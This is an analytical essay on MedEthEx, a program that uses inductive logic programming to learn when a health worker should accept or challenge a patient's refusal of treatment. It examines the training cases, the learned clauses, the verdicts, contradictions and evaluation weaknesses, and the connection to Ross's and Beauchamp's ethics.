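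Without negative examples, the program could match every verdict by learning that each action supersedes every other. Swapping the two actions in a case produces a negative example without extra work for the ethicist, but the example is valid only if one action is better than the other. An ethicist who thinks both are acceptable cannot teach the program this, because it requires them to name the correct action.

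### How the program narrows its rule

Before training, the rule is supersedes(A1, A2) with no "if" part, so it holds for any two actions in either order. The rule is therefore complete but not consistent, so training has to narrow it.

The program does this by adding conditions that use a second predicate, "favors". Each condition specifies a duty, the action that the duty favours, and a whole number from 1 to 4. The range ends at 4 because that is the largest possible gap between two duty levels. The number has a different role for each action:

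- **When the duty favours A1, the number is a minimum.** "Non-maleficence favours A1 by at least 1" requires a duty difference of 1 or more.
- **When the duty favours A2, the number is a maximum.** "Autonomy favours A2 by at most 2" requires a duty difference of -2 or more.

In their journal article of the same year, Anderson and colleagues write both kinds of condition as lower bounds on a duty difference. A lower bound of -4 has no effect, since no difference can be smaller.

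Often several conditions would exclude the same negative example. The program chooses the "least specific specialization", which narrows the clause enough to exclude the negative example but as few other cases as possible. If "at least 1" and "at least 4" would both exclude it, the program uses "at least 1". This keeps the rule broad, so it may also apply to cases that no ethicist has judged.

MedEthEx learns its rule through small refinements, an approach the team took from HYPER, a program presented in *Refining Complete Hypotheses in ILP* (Bratko, 1999). Most ILP programs build a rule one clause at a time, adding whichever clause scores best at that moment. Bratko pointed out that this can produce unnecessarily long rules and has difficulty with recursion, where a rule refers to itself. HYPER therefore refines the whole rule at once. MedEthEx still builds its rule clause by clause, generating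 each clause to cover a particular training case.

For each new training case, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Store the ethicist's verdict as a positive example and its swapped version as a negative one.
2. If a clause covers a negative example, add or tighten a condition just enough to exclude it, while keeping the positive example that the clause is there to cover.
3. If no clause covers the new positive example, start a new clause without conditions and narrow it in the same way.
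4. Stop when the rule is complete and consistent for all the cases so far.

### A patient who is afraid of medication

In the conference paper's first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because he irrationally fears medication. The antibiotic would almost certainly cure an infection that is otherwise likely to kill him. An irrational fear is an internal constraint, so his decision is not fully autonomous, and the ethicist judges that the health care worker should try again to persuade him.

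Trying again scores +2 for non-maleficence, +2 for beneficence and -1 for autonomy. Accepting scores -2, -2 and +1. The two examples are therefore:

| Example | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: try again over accept | 4 | 4 | -2 |
| Negative: accept over try again | -4 | -4 | 2 |

The starting rule covers both rows. To exclude the negative one, the program adds a single condition:

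supersedes(A1, A2) if non-maleficence favours A1 by at least 1

The positive example meets this condition because 4 is at least 1, and the negative example does not because -4 is less than 1. The rule is now complete and consistent, so the program stops.

The rule is bad medical ethics. It requires the health worker to try again whenever treatment could prevent harm, which is 12 of the 18 possible cases, even if the patient's decision is fully autonomous. It makes no recommendation in the other six, so it never recommends accepting a refusal. But the program has been trained on only one case so far, and the rule gives the right answer in that case.

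The number 1 in the condition comes partly from MedEthEx's "favors" predicate, which requires a duty that favours A1 to do so by at least 1 from the start. If the program had instead raised the lower bound on non-maleficence from -4 until the negative example dropped out, it would have stopped at -3. The rule would then have allowed one action to supersede another even when it was worse for non-maleficence and no better in any other way. Michael and Susan Anderson ran into this problem with GenEth, a later program described in *GENETH* (2013) that raises lower bounds one step at a time. In their example with a single duty, whose differences run from -2 to 2, the bound first stops at -1, which lets in ties. They then treat ties as negative examples, which pushes the bound up to 1.

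### A patient with religious objections

The second patient refuses the same kind of antibiotic for the same kind of infection, but he does so because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medication. The ethicist judges that the health worker should accept the refusal. Anderson and colleagues explain that a health worker must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision, even when she disagrees with it, because patients should control what happens to their bodies.

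This verdict contradicts the rule. Because non-maleficence favours trying again by 4, the rule covers the new negative example (try again over accept) but not the new positive example (accept over try again).

The program first has to repair the existing clause. Only autonomy distinguishes the new negative example from the positive example in the fear case. It favours accepting (A2) by 2 when the patient is afraid and by 3 when he objects on religious grounds, so the program adds the condition that autonomy may favour A2 by at most 2. Raising the minimum for non-maleficence, even to 4, would not separate the examples, because the difference is 4 in both. The difference for beneficence is also the same in both.

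It then needs a clause for accepting the religious refusal. That example has differences of -4, -4 and 3, while the negative example from the fear case has -4, -4 and 2. Again only autonomy separates them, and the least demanding condition that works is a minimum of 3. The rule now has two clauses, either of which is enough:

- **Harm clause**: supersedes(A1, A2) if non-maleficence favours A1 by at least 1 and autonomy favours A2 by at most 2.
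- **Autonomy clause**: supersedes(A1, A2) if autonomy favours A1 by at least 3.

The rule covers both positive examples and neither of the negative ones:

| Example | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Harm clause | Autonomy clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, positive: try again over accept | 4 | 4 | -2 | Holds | Fails |
| Fear, negative: accept over try again | -4 | -4 | 2 | Fails | Fails |
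| Religion, positive: accept over try again | -4 | -4 | 3 | Fails | Holds |
| Religion, negative: try again over accept | 4 | 4 | -3 | Fails | Fails |

Under the rule, the health worker in the refusal dilemma should accept any fully autonomous refusal, but should try again to change the patient's mind if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment could prevent harm.

No single clause made of lower bounds could cover both positive examples without also covering a negative one. To cover both, a clause would need bounds no higher than -4 for non-maleficence, -4 for beneficence and -2 for autonomy, and the negative example from the fear case, with -4, -4 and 2, would meet all three. So Bratko's complaint about unnecessarily long rules does not apply here. It does not apply to the four training cases in the journal article either, because no clause of this kind can cover any two of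 their positive examples without also covering a negative one.

### Advice on a new case

The antibiotic example from the previous section is a good test of the rule. The patient again has long-standing religious objections, but without the antibiotic he faces only mild complications. This case is new because both training cases involved a likely death.

The program subtracts one action's duty levels from the other's and checks the rule with the actions in each order. The check uses resolution, an automatic method of proving theorems, although with this rule the proof only requires comparing a few numbers.

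| Order | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept over try again | -2 | -2 | 3 | The autonomy clause holds |
| Try again over accept | 2 | 2 | -3 | Neither clause holds |

In the second row, the difference for non-maleficence is large enough for the harm clause, but autonomy favours accepting by 3, and the clause allows at most 2. Only supersedes(Accept, Try again) is true, so the program recommends accepting the refusal.

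The program's answer depends heavily on the autonomy score. If the doctor instead attributed the refusal to fear of the congregation, autonomy would favour accepting it by only 2. That is too little to satisfy the autonomy clause, and trying again would satisfy the harm clause. The program would therefore advise the doctor to try again, although the illness and the treatment are the same.

After these two training cases, the rule gives an answer in 15 of the 18 possible cases. It recommends accepting the patient's decision in the nine cases where that decision is fully autonomous, and trying again in the six where it is not and treatment could prevent harm. The program makes no recommendation in the remaining three, where the decision is not fully autonomous and treatment could not prevent harm, even if treatment could greatly improve the patient's life.

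### What the search takes for granted

Two cases can settle so many others only because the program relies on assumptions about how duties work. Some come from the order in which it tries conditions, and others from the form a condition can take.

The program first tries the duties that favour the right action, which in the fear case are non-maleficence and beneficence. This saves time, because a lower bound on a duty that opposes the right action can never separate a case's positive example from the negative example made by swapping its two actions. In the fear case, autonomy has a difference of -2 in the positive example and 2 in the negative one, so any lower bound that lets in the first also lets in the second. Such a duty helps only when the program has to exclude a negative example from a different case, as it did after the religious refusal.

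The fear case gives no reason to prefer non-maleficence to beneficence. Both duties favour trying again by 4, and a condition on either would exclude the negative example. The program may have picked non-maleficence simply because it came first in the list. If it had picked beneficence, the religious case would have led to the same autonomy clause, but with a benefit clause in place of the harm clause. The program would then have given bad advice in a case from the journal article. A patient with a virus that has to run its course refuses a medicine that could only relieve some of his symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The ethicist's verdict is to accept his decision, since so little good could come of changing his mind. With the benefit clause, the program would have advised the doctor to try again, whereas the actual rule leaves the decision to the doctor.

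The program also puts conditions on as few duties as possible, which Anderson and colleagues call a bias of their particular implementation. In effect, it treats a duty as irrelevant until a training case requires a condition on it. After the fear case, it therefore ignored autonomy and gave the wrong answer for six kinds of fully autonomous refusal. After the religious case, it still ignores beneficence. The most cautious alternative would require every duty difference to be at least as large as in the training case. But the program would then have learned almost nothing from the fear case, because none of the other 17 cases meets that standard.

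The program assumes that if one action supersedes another, it still does so when any duty favours it more strongly. This assumption does most to extend the verdict in the religious case to other patients. Anderson and colleagues call it a "commonsense inference". No training case could overturn it, because every condition in the rule is a lower bound on how strongly a duty favours the action. The program cannot learn, for instance, that a moderate benefit justifies trying again to change the patient's mind but a huge one does not.

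The assumption is reasonable for this dilemma, because it's hard to see how preventing more harm could weaken the case for another conversation. It also fits Ross's theory, in which keeping a promise or helping someone always counts in favour of an act. But the assumption depends on the scores being accurate. If a treatment prevents more harm but has worse side effects, the case for another conversation may well be weaker, and the program would not account for this because it does not record side effects.

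Much of what the program appears to have learned comes from this assumption. Two of the 15 cases it can answer are the training cases, and another eight follow from the religious case. If the health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably be fatal, she should also accept one with less at stake.

The other five do not follow from either verdict. In each, the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and treatment could prevent harm, but there is less to gain than in the fear case. In one, a frightened patient risks only mild complications and would get no other benefit from treatment. The ethicist thought that a probable death justified trying again, but this does not show that a mild complication would. The program still recommends trying again because no negative example rules it out.

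Anderson and colleagues accept that such extensions are "somewhat speculative". They argue that it is safe to assume the rule is right about them until a case shows otherwise, and that the program can then change the clause. That is reasonable during training, when an ethicist is checking the results, but riskier once health workers rely on the advice, because the program presents a speculative answer in the same way as one that follows from a verdict. Leaving those five cases to the user would have been safer.

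### Did the program need inductive logic programming?

Anderson and colleagues chose inductive logic programming (ILP) because they did not know how the duties relate to one another and thought fixed weights were too limited to express the possible relationships. They also wanted a computer to be able to check the rule's consistency, and they argued that logic makes it easier to write down, consult and update commonsense background knowledge about duties.

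They were right about fixed weights, given the way they scored the cases. Weights can handle the two cases from the conference paper. With 0.3 for non-maleficence, 0.3 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy, trying again wins by 2.4 to 2 in the fear case and accepting wins by 3 to 2.4 in the religious case. The difficulty comes with a further patient in the journal article, who has incurable cancer. He refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he no longer has cancer. The ethicist's verdict is to try again. Non-maleficence and beneficence each favour this by 2, and autonomy favours accepting by 2. The weights would therefore have to meet two conditions:

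- **Religious case**: 3 × autonomy > 4 × (non-maleficence + beneficence)
- **Cancer case**: 2 × (non-maleficence + beneficence) > 2 × autonomy

No positive weights fit both the religious case and the cancer case. The weights of non-maleficence and beneficence must add up to less than three quarters of the weight of autonomy in the religious case, but to more than the weight of autonomy in the cancer case.

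This is partly due to the scoring, in which full autonomy adds only 1 to its duty difference while severe harm adds 2. If a fully autonomous decision gave a difference of 7 instead, weights of 1.1 for non-maleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would agree with the journal article's finished principle in all 18 cases. The verdicts therefore rule out weights only in combination with these particular duty levels.

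Even if weights fail, the program may not have needed ILP. As Dyoub and colleagues explain, ILP's distinctive strength is learning about relations between things, which ordinary machine learning cannot easily describe. An ILP program might learn, for example, that one person is another's ancestor if the first is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of the second. In MedEthEx, by contrast, each example consists of three numbers, and each clause of the rule sets a minimum for one or more of them. "Supersedes" does relate two actions, but the program subtracts their levels before it applies the rule, so the learning task is to sort triples of numbers into two groups. A simple decision tree could represent the two-clause rule with two yes-or-no questions: is the decision fully autonomous, and if not, could treatment prevent harm?

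The rule also does not answer the team's questions about how duties relate to one another. Its clauses rank actions, and every training case offers only two actions, so no verdict can show whether the ranking is transitive. In a dilemma with three actions, the two-clause rule can in fact go round in a circle. Suppose the actions are equal on beneficence and have these other levels:

| Action | Non-maleficence | Autonomy |
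|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | -2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | -1 | 2 |

X supersedes Y and Y supersedes Z under the harm clause, because in each pair non-maleficence favours the first action by 1 and autonomy opposes it by only 2. But Z supersedes X under the autonomy clause, because autonomy favours Z by 4. The rule therefore cannot pick a best action among the three. This does not matter in the refusal dilemma, which has only two actions. However, Anderson and Anderson assume in *GENETH* that the relation is transitive, so that a machine can use it to sort a list of possible actions, and rules made of minimums are not guaranteed to be transitive.

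The argument from consistency is sound but needs little logic. The two-clause rule never makes two actions supersede each other. If the harm clause favours one action, non-maleficence must count against the other, and autonomy cannot favour the other by the 3 points it would need. If the autonomy clause favours one action, autonomy counts against the other by at least 3, which rules out both clauses for it. A computer could also quickly check all 729 possible combinations of duty differences. Neither method would have found the circle above, because it appears only in comparisons of three actions.

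MedEthEx's main piece of background knowledge is the definition of "favors", which consists of a subtraction and a comparison. Dyoub and colleagues say that background knowledge lets ILP programs generalise from few examples. The definition does help MedEthEx do this, because it builds in the assumption that a larger difference never counts against an action. But any program that learned minimums for the three differences could make the same assumption.

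GenEth is further evidence that minimums were enough. It narrows a rule by raising the minimums on duty differences, a method Anderson and Anderson describe with the broader term "inductive concept learning". They tested it on a similar dilemma, in which a machine reminds a patient to take medication and must decide whether to notify an overseer when the patient refuses. After three cases, GenEth found a rule that they considered equivalent to MedEthEx's for this dilemma. But GenEth had only one level for respecting the patient's autonomy, so it did not have to learn to distinguish a fully autonomous refusal from a doubtful one.

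ILP produced a rule that people can read and question. A doctor who disagrees with the advice about the religious patient can look up the autonomy clause and see that the program requires a difference of at least 3. In GenEth, users can also trace a clause back to the cases behind it, and Anderson and Anderson suggest that a machine could use those cases to justify its actions. A decision tree would be just as easy to read, but a set of weights would not. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 1, the doctor would learn only that accepting scored 0.6 points higher.

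## The learned principle and its verdicts beyond the training cases

In 2006 the team published two finished rules for the refusal dilemma, one learned from five training cases in a conference paper and one learned from four in a journal article. The rules give the same advice in all 18 cases that the dilemma allows, though they differ outside those cases.

### The training cases

The conference paper's training started with the two patients who refused a life-saving antibiotic, one because of an irrational fear and the other on religious grounds. The harm and autonomy clauses learned from those cases agree with the finished rule wherever they give an answer, so the program had no reason to change them when it trained on the three later cases. But neither clause applies when a refusal is not fully autonomous and treatment could not prevent any harm. Under the finished rule, the health worker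 should then try again if treatment could improve the patient's life significantly, and accept the refusal if it could bring only some benefit or none. This takes at least two more clauses, because any single set of minimums that covered both kinds of case would also cover a wrong answer.

In the journal article, Anderson and colleagues keep the religious patient, omit the frightened one, and add three men whose refusals are not fully autonomous.

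Two of these cases have already come up. The man with the virus refuses a medicine for his symptoms because of false rumours, and the doctor should accept his decision. The man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that the cancer is gone. The doctor should try again to persuade him, because if he keeps refusing, he will lose the chance of a somewhat longer life, which he might later regret.

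The last man has a very large, noncancerous growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him because of it, and his career and social life have suffered. Simple, safe surgery would remove it, but he refuses because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor is convinced that the growth has made him depressed and that surgery could vastly improve his life, so here too the doctor should try again.

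The duty differences for the four cases, with the right action first, are as follows:

| Patient | Right action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious objection | Accept | -4 | -4 | 3 |
| Virus | Accept | 0 | -2 | 2 |
| Incurable cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | -2 |
| Facial growth | Try again | 0 | 4 | -2 |

### The rule from four cases

The program wrote one clause for each patient. As before, a lower bound of -4 has no effect.

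| Clause | Written for | Non-maleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy clause | Religious objection | -4 | -4 | 3 |
| Low-stakes clause | Virus | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| Harm clause | Incurable cancer | 1 | -4 | -2 |
| Benefit clause | Facial growth | -4 | 3 | -2 |

One action supersedes another if the differences between them meet all three bounds in at least one row. (The team did not use these names for the clauses.) The autonomy and harm clauses have the same thresholds as the two clauses in the conference paper. The harm clause also covers the frightened patient, even though the journal article leaves him out.

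Each bound in the low-stakes clause is one step above the value for a wrong answer in one of the training cases. Wrongly accepting the cancer patient's refusal has a difference of -2 for non-maleficence, so that bound is -1. Wrongly accepting the refusal of the man with the growth has a difference of -4 for beneficence, so that bound is -3. Wrongly trying again with the virus patient has a difference of -2 for autonomy, so that bound is -1. Oddly, a clause written to let a patient's wishes stand can therefore hold even when autonomy counts slightly against the action it recommends. This never happens in the refusal dilemma, where autonomy always favours one action by at least 2, but it causes trouble in other dilemmas.

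### The 18 verdicts

Both finished rules give the following advice:

| Harm that treatment could prevent | Benefit it could bring | Fully autonomous refusal | Refusal not fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accept | Accept |
| None | Some | Accept | Accept (virus) |
| None | Significant | Accept | Try again (facial growth) |
| Some | None | Accept | Try again |
| Some | Some | Accept | Try again (cancer) |
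| Some | Significant | Accept | Try again |
| Severe | None | Accept | Try again |
| Severe | Some | Accept | Try again |
| Severe | Significant | Accept (religious objection) | Try again (irrational fear) |

Under the learned principle, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and any harm, or a large loss of benefit, is at stake. The resulting advice is to accept the refusal in 11 cases and to try again to change the patient's mind in seven.

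The clause about a large loss of benefit changes the advice in only one of the 18 cases, that of the man with the facial growth. Anderson and colleagues write that this clause covers "the last remaining positive cases", but by their own count none remained. They count four training cases, eight more covered by the autonomy clause, one by the low-stakes clause and five by the harm clause, which makes 18.

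The principle is plausible but not obviously right at either end of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes a sliding scale for paternalism (interfering with people's choices for their own good). On this scale, preventing a great harm can justify a trivial intrusion on autonomy, but preventing a minor harm cannot justify a serious intrusion. One more conversation is a small intrusion and death is a great harm, so the scale gives some support to trying again even with the religious patient. Under the learned principle, no harm is great enough to justify trying again with that patient.

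The entry also reports wide agreement that paternalism is justified only if it is very likely to succeed. This helps to defend the verdict on the religious patient, since another conversation will probably not change a long-standing belief. It does not help to defend the same verdict on a fully autonomous patient who is still undecided.

The entry requires a substantial harm or loss before paternalism can be justified, whereas the learned principle requires only some harm. MedEthEx gives trying again the same score whether it means explaining the facts a second time or putting pressure on the patient. The lower threshold makes sense for a second explanation, which is hardly paternalism, but less sense for pressure.

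*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) omits the requirement that the refusal be less than fully autonomous when it restates the principle for a later application, a robot that reminds patients to take their medication. This wording would change seven of the nine verdicts on fully autonomous refusals in the table above from "accept" to "try again".

### How the adviser reaches and justifies an answer

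Suppose a woman with a broken hip turns down physiotherapy. Her painkillers leave her too drowsy to think it over, so her decision is not fully autonomous. Without physiotherapy she will probably have some lasting stiffness, and with it she would probably walk much better. The program tests each action against the other:

| Order | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Clauses that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
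| Try again over accept | 2 | 4 | -2 | Harm, benefit |
| Accept over try again | -2 | -4 | 2 | None |

The program recommends trying again because it supersedes accepting and nothing supersedes it. Anderson and colleagues describe the procedure as a search for one action that supersedes all the others. They say the program presents this action as ethically correct in the sense that it is consistent with the training.

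The program also gives the user a justification drawn from the clauses, that the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and that accepting it would lead to harm that treatment could have prevented. A user who wants more can look up the training case behind a clause, such as the case of the man with cancer for the harm clause.

If the nurse asks why slight stiffness should be enough to challenge a refusal, the cancer case is a poor precedent to cite, because that man was going to lose months of his life. The threshold is this low because no training case required a higher one.

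The finished rule also never leaves a hard decision to the user, although the team valued that option in an adviser. After two training cases, the rule gave no verdict on three kinds of refusal, but after four it gives one for every kind.

### Does the principle support Ross?

Anderson and colleagues argue that the principle supports Ross's view that violations of non-maleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence. Their evidence is that when a refusal is not fully autonomous, some harm is enough to justify trying again, but some benefit is not.

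The four training cases do not establish this difference. A clean test would compare a patient who faces some harm but no loss of benefit with one who faces some loss of benefit but no harm. The virus patient faces only a loss of benefit, but no patient in the training set faces only harm. The cancer patient faces some of both.

In fact, a rule that treats harm and benefit exactly alike also fits the verdicts. Give each of them 0, 1 or 2 points, and challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous when the points add up to at least 2:

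| Patient | Harm | Benefit | Total | Ethicist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | 0 | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| Incurable cancer | 1 | 1 | 2 | Try again |
| Facial growth | 0 | 2 | 2 | Try again |
| Irrational fear | 2 | 2 | 4 | Try again |

This equal-weight rule differs from the learned one in only one of the 18 cases, that of a patient who faces some harm, would gain no other benefit from treatment and has not decided fully autonomously. The learned rule's answer is to try again, while the equal-weight rule's is to accept. Anderson and colleagues treat the learned rule's answers in all 14 untrained cases as correct, and if they are right about this one, harm does count for more. But their article presents no such patient and gives no reason for the verdict, so the support for Ross rests on an answer that the program produced for a case outside its training.

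The program's broad reading of non-maleficence is also a problem here. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross's more stringent duty is only that of "not injuring others". For example, he says people should not in general steal from one person to give alms to another. A doctor who accepts a patient's refusal does not injure anyone.

Tom Beauchamp, whose theory MedEthEx was supposed to implement, distinguishes non-maleficence from beneficence in the same way as Ross. His 1994 article *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* defines non-maleficence as avoiding the causation of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on beneficence likewise counts preventing and removing harm as ways of benefiting people. By these definitions, both of the program's thresholds concern beneficence. The difference between them may show that rescuing people from something bad matters more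 than improving a life that is already tolerable, but that is not Ross's claim.

The learned principle depends on how the harms and benefits in the cancer case are classified. Anderson and colleagues count the same few months twice, as a harm because the patient dies sooner and as a benefit he misses by not living somewhat longer. If the months counted only as some benefit, the cancer patient would have the same duty levels as the virus patient. The ethicist gave opposite verdicts on the two men, so no rule based on those levels could agree with both. An ethicist could avoid this conflict by calling the extra months a significant benefit, but the case would then match the facial growth case, and no training case in the article would be left to support a lower threshold for harm.

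Ross's claim that avoiding harm takes priority over doing good applies only when the two conflict. They never conflict in the refusal dilemma, because neither ever favours accepting the patient's refusal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Ross, he allowed an exception when the good very substantially outweighs the evil. Testing this view would require cases in which helping a patient means injuring that patient or someone else, but MedEthEx was given none.

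Beauchamp would probably not have expected a ranking to emerge, since he writes that the principles approach does not rank its rules by priority. He recommends "specification", which means adding detail to broad principles until they can guide decisions in a particular setting. In his example, doctors may do research on their own patients only if they fully disclose both roles and any conflicts of interest to them. The principle MedEthEx learned similarly specifies what respect for autonomy requires of health workers when a patient refuses treatment. It is more useful as a rule for that situation than as evidence about the general weight of two duties.

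### The rule outside the refusal dilemma

The lower bounds in the published clauses apply to all 729 triples of duty differences, not only the 36 that the refusal dilemma uses. The team did not report the following counts, which are calculated here from the four-case rule in the journal article.

In 578 of the 729 triples, exactly one of the two actions supersedes the other. In the remaining 151, each action supersedes the other, so there is no triple in which neither does.

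Of the 151 contradictions, 80 occur because the harm clause favours one action while the benefit clause favours the other. A treatment with side effects can produce one. Suppose a man refuses a drug because of a false rumour, and the drug would significantly improve his life but also do him some harm. MedEthEx has no way to record this case, though its scale could represent it. Trying again to change his mind would score -1 for non-maleficence, +2 for beneficence and -1 for autonomy, and accepting his refusal would score +1, -2 and +1.

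| Order | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Clause that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept over try again | 2 | -4 | 2 | Harm |
| Try again over accept | -2 | 4 | -2 | Benefit |

Under the rule, each action is ethically preferable to the other. Both would therefore qualify when the program searches for an action that supersedes all the others, and a program that stopped at the first qualifying action would recommend whichever one it tested first.

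Ross's claim concerns conflicts in which non-maleficence favours one action and beneficence favours the other. There are 16 such conflicts if autonomy favours neither action. The action that is better for non-maleficence wins outright in six of them, and the rule contradicts itself in the other ten. Beneficence never wins outright, even when it favours its action by 4 and non-maleficence opposes it by only 1. These results partly fit Ross's claim, but they don't allow for his exception, and none of them comes from an ethicist's verdict.

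The other 71 contradictions all involve the low-stakes clause. In three of them, one action is worse than the other on every duty and still supersedes it. The triples are (-1, -1, -1), (-1, -2, -1) and (-1, -3, -1), with the duties in the usual order of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. For the second, imagine these two actions:

| Action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
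| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |

B prevents some harm, improves the patient's life significantly and follows a fully autonomous wish. A does none of these things, yet it supersedes B because the differences of -1, -2 and -1 all meet the bounds of the low-stakes clause. B also supersedes A, so the rule supports the better action but does not rule out the worse one. In 12 other triples, one action supersedes another despite being worse on one or two duties and no better on the rest. Two actions with identical levels also supersede each other.

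Anderson and colleagues chose logical clauses partly because a computer can automatically confirm that such a principle is consistent across all cases. The published rule is consistent for the 18 refusals but not over the whole space that the article plots. A program could have found the contradictions quickly. They came in with the clauses for low stakes and large benefits, since the earlier rule, which has only the harm and autonomy clauses, has none.

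The conference paper's five-case rule has a different fault. One of its conditions is that autonomy favours the second action by at most 2. Read literally, this fails if autonomy favours the first action. The rule therefore gives no verdict on the triple (2, 2, 1), which should be an easy choice because the first action is better on every duty. The harm clause fails because autonomy favours the first action. The autonomy clause fails because a difference of 1 is less than 3, and a beneficence difference of 2 is too small to count as a large benefit. The rule would give a verdict if "at most 2" also covered cases where autonomy favours the first action. The journal article's lower bounds work that way, and under them an action that is better on every duty always supersedes the other, though in three of these triples the worse action also supersedes the better one.

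### The team's defence

Anderson and colleagues state the principle "in relation to the type of dilemma under consideration", not as a general theory of the three duties. They list its use in other dilemmas with the same duties as a question for future research. None of the contradictions affects a patient whom MedEthEx can describe, and the principle is consistent and complete when applied to refusals.

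They again defend the speculative parts of the rule by saying that it is safe to assume the rule is right until a new case corrects it, and the method can make such corrections. Suppose an ethicist decides that the doctor should try again with the man whose drug has side effects. The harm clause wrongly supports accepting his refusal, so the program has to tighten the clause. Only the bound on beneficence can change while the clause still covers the cancer case, and raising it from -4 to -3 is enough. That one verdict would reduce the number of contradictions from 151 to 111.

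However, the refusal dilemma as the team defined it could not produce this correction. The rule already gives the verdict they consider right in all 18 cases, so adding more patients of the same kind would not change any clause. Correcting the rule would require cases in which treatment can do harm, or another type of dilemma. Until then, no one can test the assumption that the rule is right elsewhere.

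The assumption is also wrong in at least some cases, which can be identified without an ethicist. If "supersedes" means "is ethically preferable to", two actions cannot supersede each other, whatever the correct verdict is. The program could check for this before giving advice and make no recommendation when each action supersedes the other. It would then no longer give an answer in 151 triples, including the three in which one action is better on every duty, and it would leave a decision like the one about the drug with side effects to the health worker.

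## What four or five chosen cases can show

In their journal article, Anderson and colleagues write that MedEthEx "needed only four" training cases to produce a principle covering all 18 possible refusals, and that this supports their approach. They did not test whether the program could correctly predict the verdicts on the other 14, though a reader who knows other machine learning might assume they had. To test that, they would have had to pick cases without regard to their answers, get verdicts on all of them, train on some and compare the program's advice with the rest. Instead, they picked the four cases by hand and reported no independent verdicts on the other 14. They treat the principle's answers to those as correct, on the authority of the same ethicist who had supplied the training verdicts.

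"Sufficed" therefore means that the rule gives an answer in every case and that the team found the answers acceptable. Using only four cases also saved little work in this dilemma. An ethicist could judge all 18 in an afternoon, and the other 14 verdicts would have given the team the test of the rule that it lacked. Learning from a few cases matters much more when there are too many possible cases for anyone to judge, and whether it works there depends on how well a few verdicts predict the others.

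### How much the four verdicts settle

With two possible verdicts on each of 18 cases, there are 262,144 possible tables of advice (2 to the power of 18). Only 175 of them fit the program's assumption that stronger reasons for an action never count against it. The ethicist's four verdicts then reduce the 175 to three. (These counts follow from the published scores and verdicts. The team did not report them.)

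The three remaining tables agree on 16 cases. They differ only about patients whose decision is not fully autonomous and who risk harm without treatment but would gain no other benefit from it:

| Table | Some harm, no benefit | Severe harm, no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | Accept | Try again |
| 3 | Try again | Try again |

MedEthEx learned the third, though the verdicts fit the others equally well. It did so because it sets conditions on as few duties as possible, which keeps benefit out of the harm clause.

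The four verdicts settle a lot, but only in combination with an assumption the programmers supplied, which ruled out most of the possible answers before training began. The program's success with four cases is no evidence for that assumption.

### The teacher's choice of cases

These particular four cases also settle more than most sets of four would. A verdict carries over to every case where the reasons for it are stronger, so the hardest cases for each verdict are the most informative. The religious patient is the hardest possible case for accepting a fully autonomous refusal, so accepting his refusal settles the other eight such cases.

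The virus patient and the man with the facial growth mark the boundary for benefit. Their scores differ only in how much treatment could improve their lives, and the verdict changes between them. The cancer patient is one step away from the boundary for harm, because he would gain some benefit as well as avoid some harm. If the ethicist had instead judged a patient who faced the same harm but would gain no benefit, and had reached the same verdict, the four cases would have been enough to determine the verdicts in all 18.

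If the ethicist had judged four randomly drawn cases out of the 18 in line with the finished rule, those verdicts would have settled between nine and ten cases on average, including the four. Of the 3,060 possible sets of four, only 46, about one in 67, settle 16 or more, and the team's set is one of them.

Choosing such a set of cases requires a good idea of where the verdicts change. This is a sensible way to teach, but it means that four cases being enough reflects the ethicist's knowledge of the dilemma at least as much as the program's ability to learn. In a dilemma that nobody yet understands, the teacher would not know which cases to pick.

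A common check when data are scarce is to leave out one case, train on the others and see whether the program gets the missing one right. The team did not report this check, but anyone can work through it by hand from the published cases, using the learning procedure described earlier:

| Case left out | Ethicist's verdict | Advice learned from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Religious objection | Accept | Try again |
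| Virus | Accept | Try again |
| Incurable cancer | Try again | Accept |
| Facial growth | Try again | Accept |

The program gets all four wrong. Without the religious patient's case, for example, its training cases include only decisions that are not fully autonomous, so it learns no limit on how far autonomy may oppose the harm clause and advises the doctor to keep pressing him. Without the cancer patient's case, the low-stakes clause has no limit on harm, so the program accepts a refusal that will shorten the man's life.

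This check is harsh because each of the four cases carries information that the others lack. A score of zero shows that the finished rule's agreement with its training cases is no evidence that it can predict an ethicist's next verdict, though it does not show that the rule is wrong. The case of the frightened patient from the conference paper would not help much, since the verdict on the cancer patient already implies the verdict on him.

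### Whose consensus did the program learn?

The verdicts came from Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others* and from the project's own ethicist, Susan Anderson, whose two teammates were computer scientists. The team's article cites ten pages of the book, which is mainly about patients who cannot decide for themselves. Anderson and colleagues say their ethicist's views "reflect a general consensus", but no second ethicist judged the cases independently, so that claim rests on the team's word.

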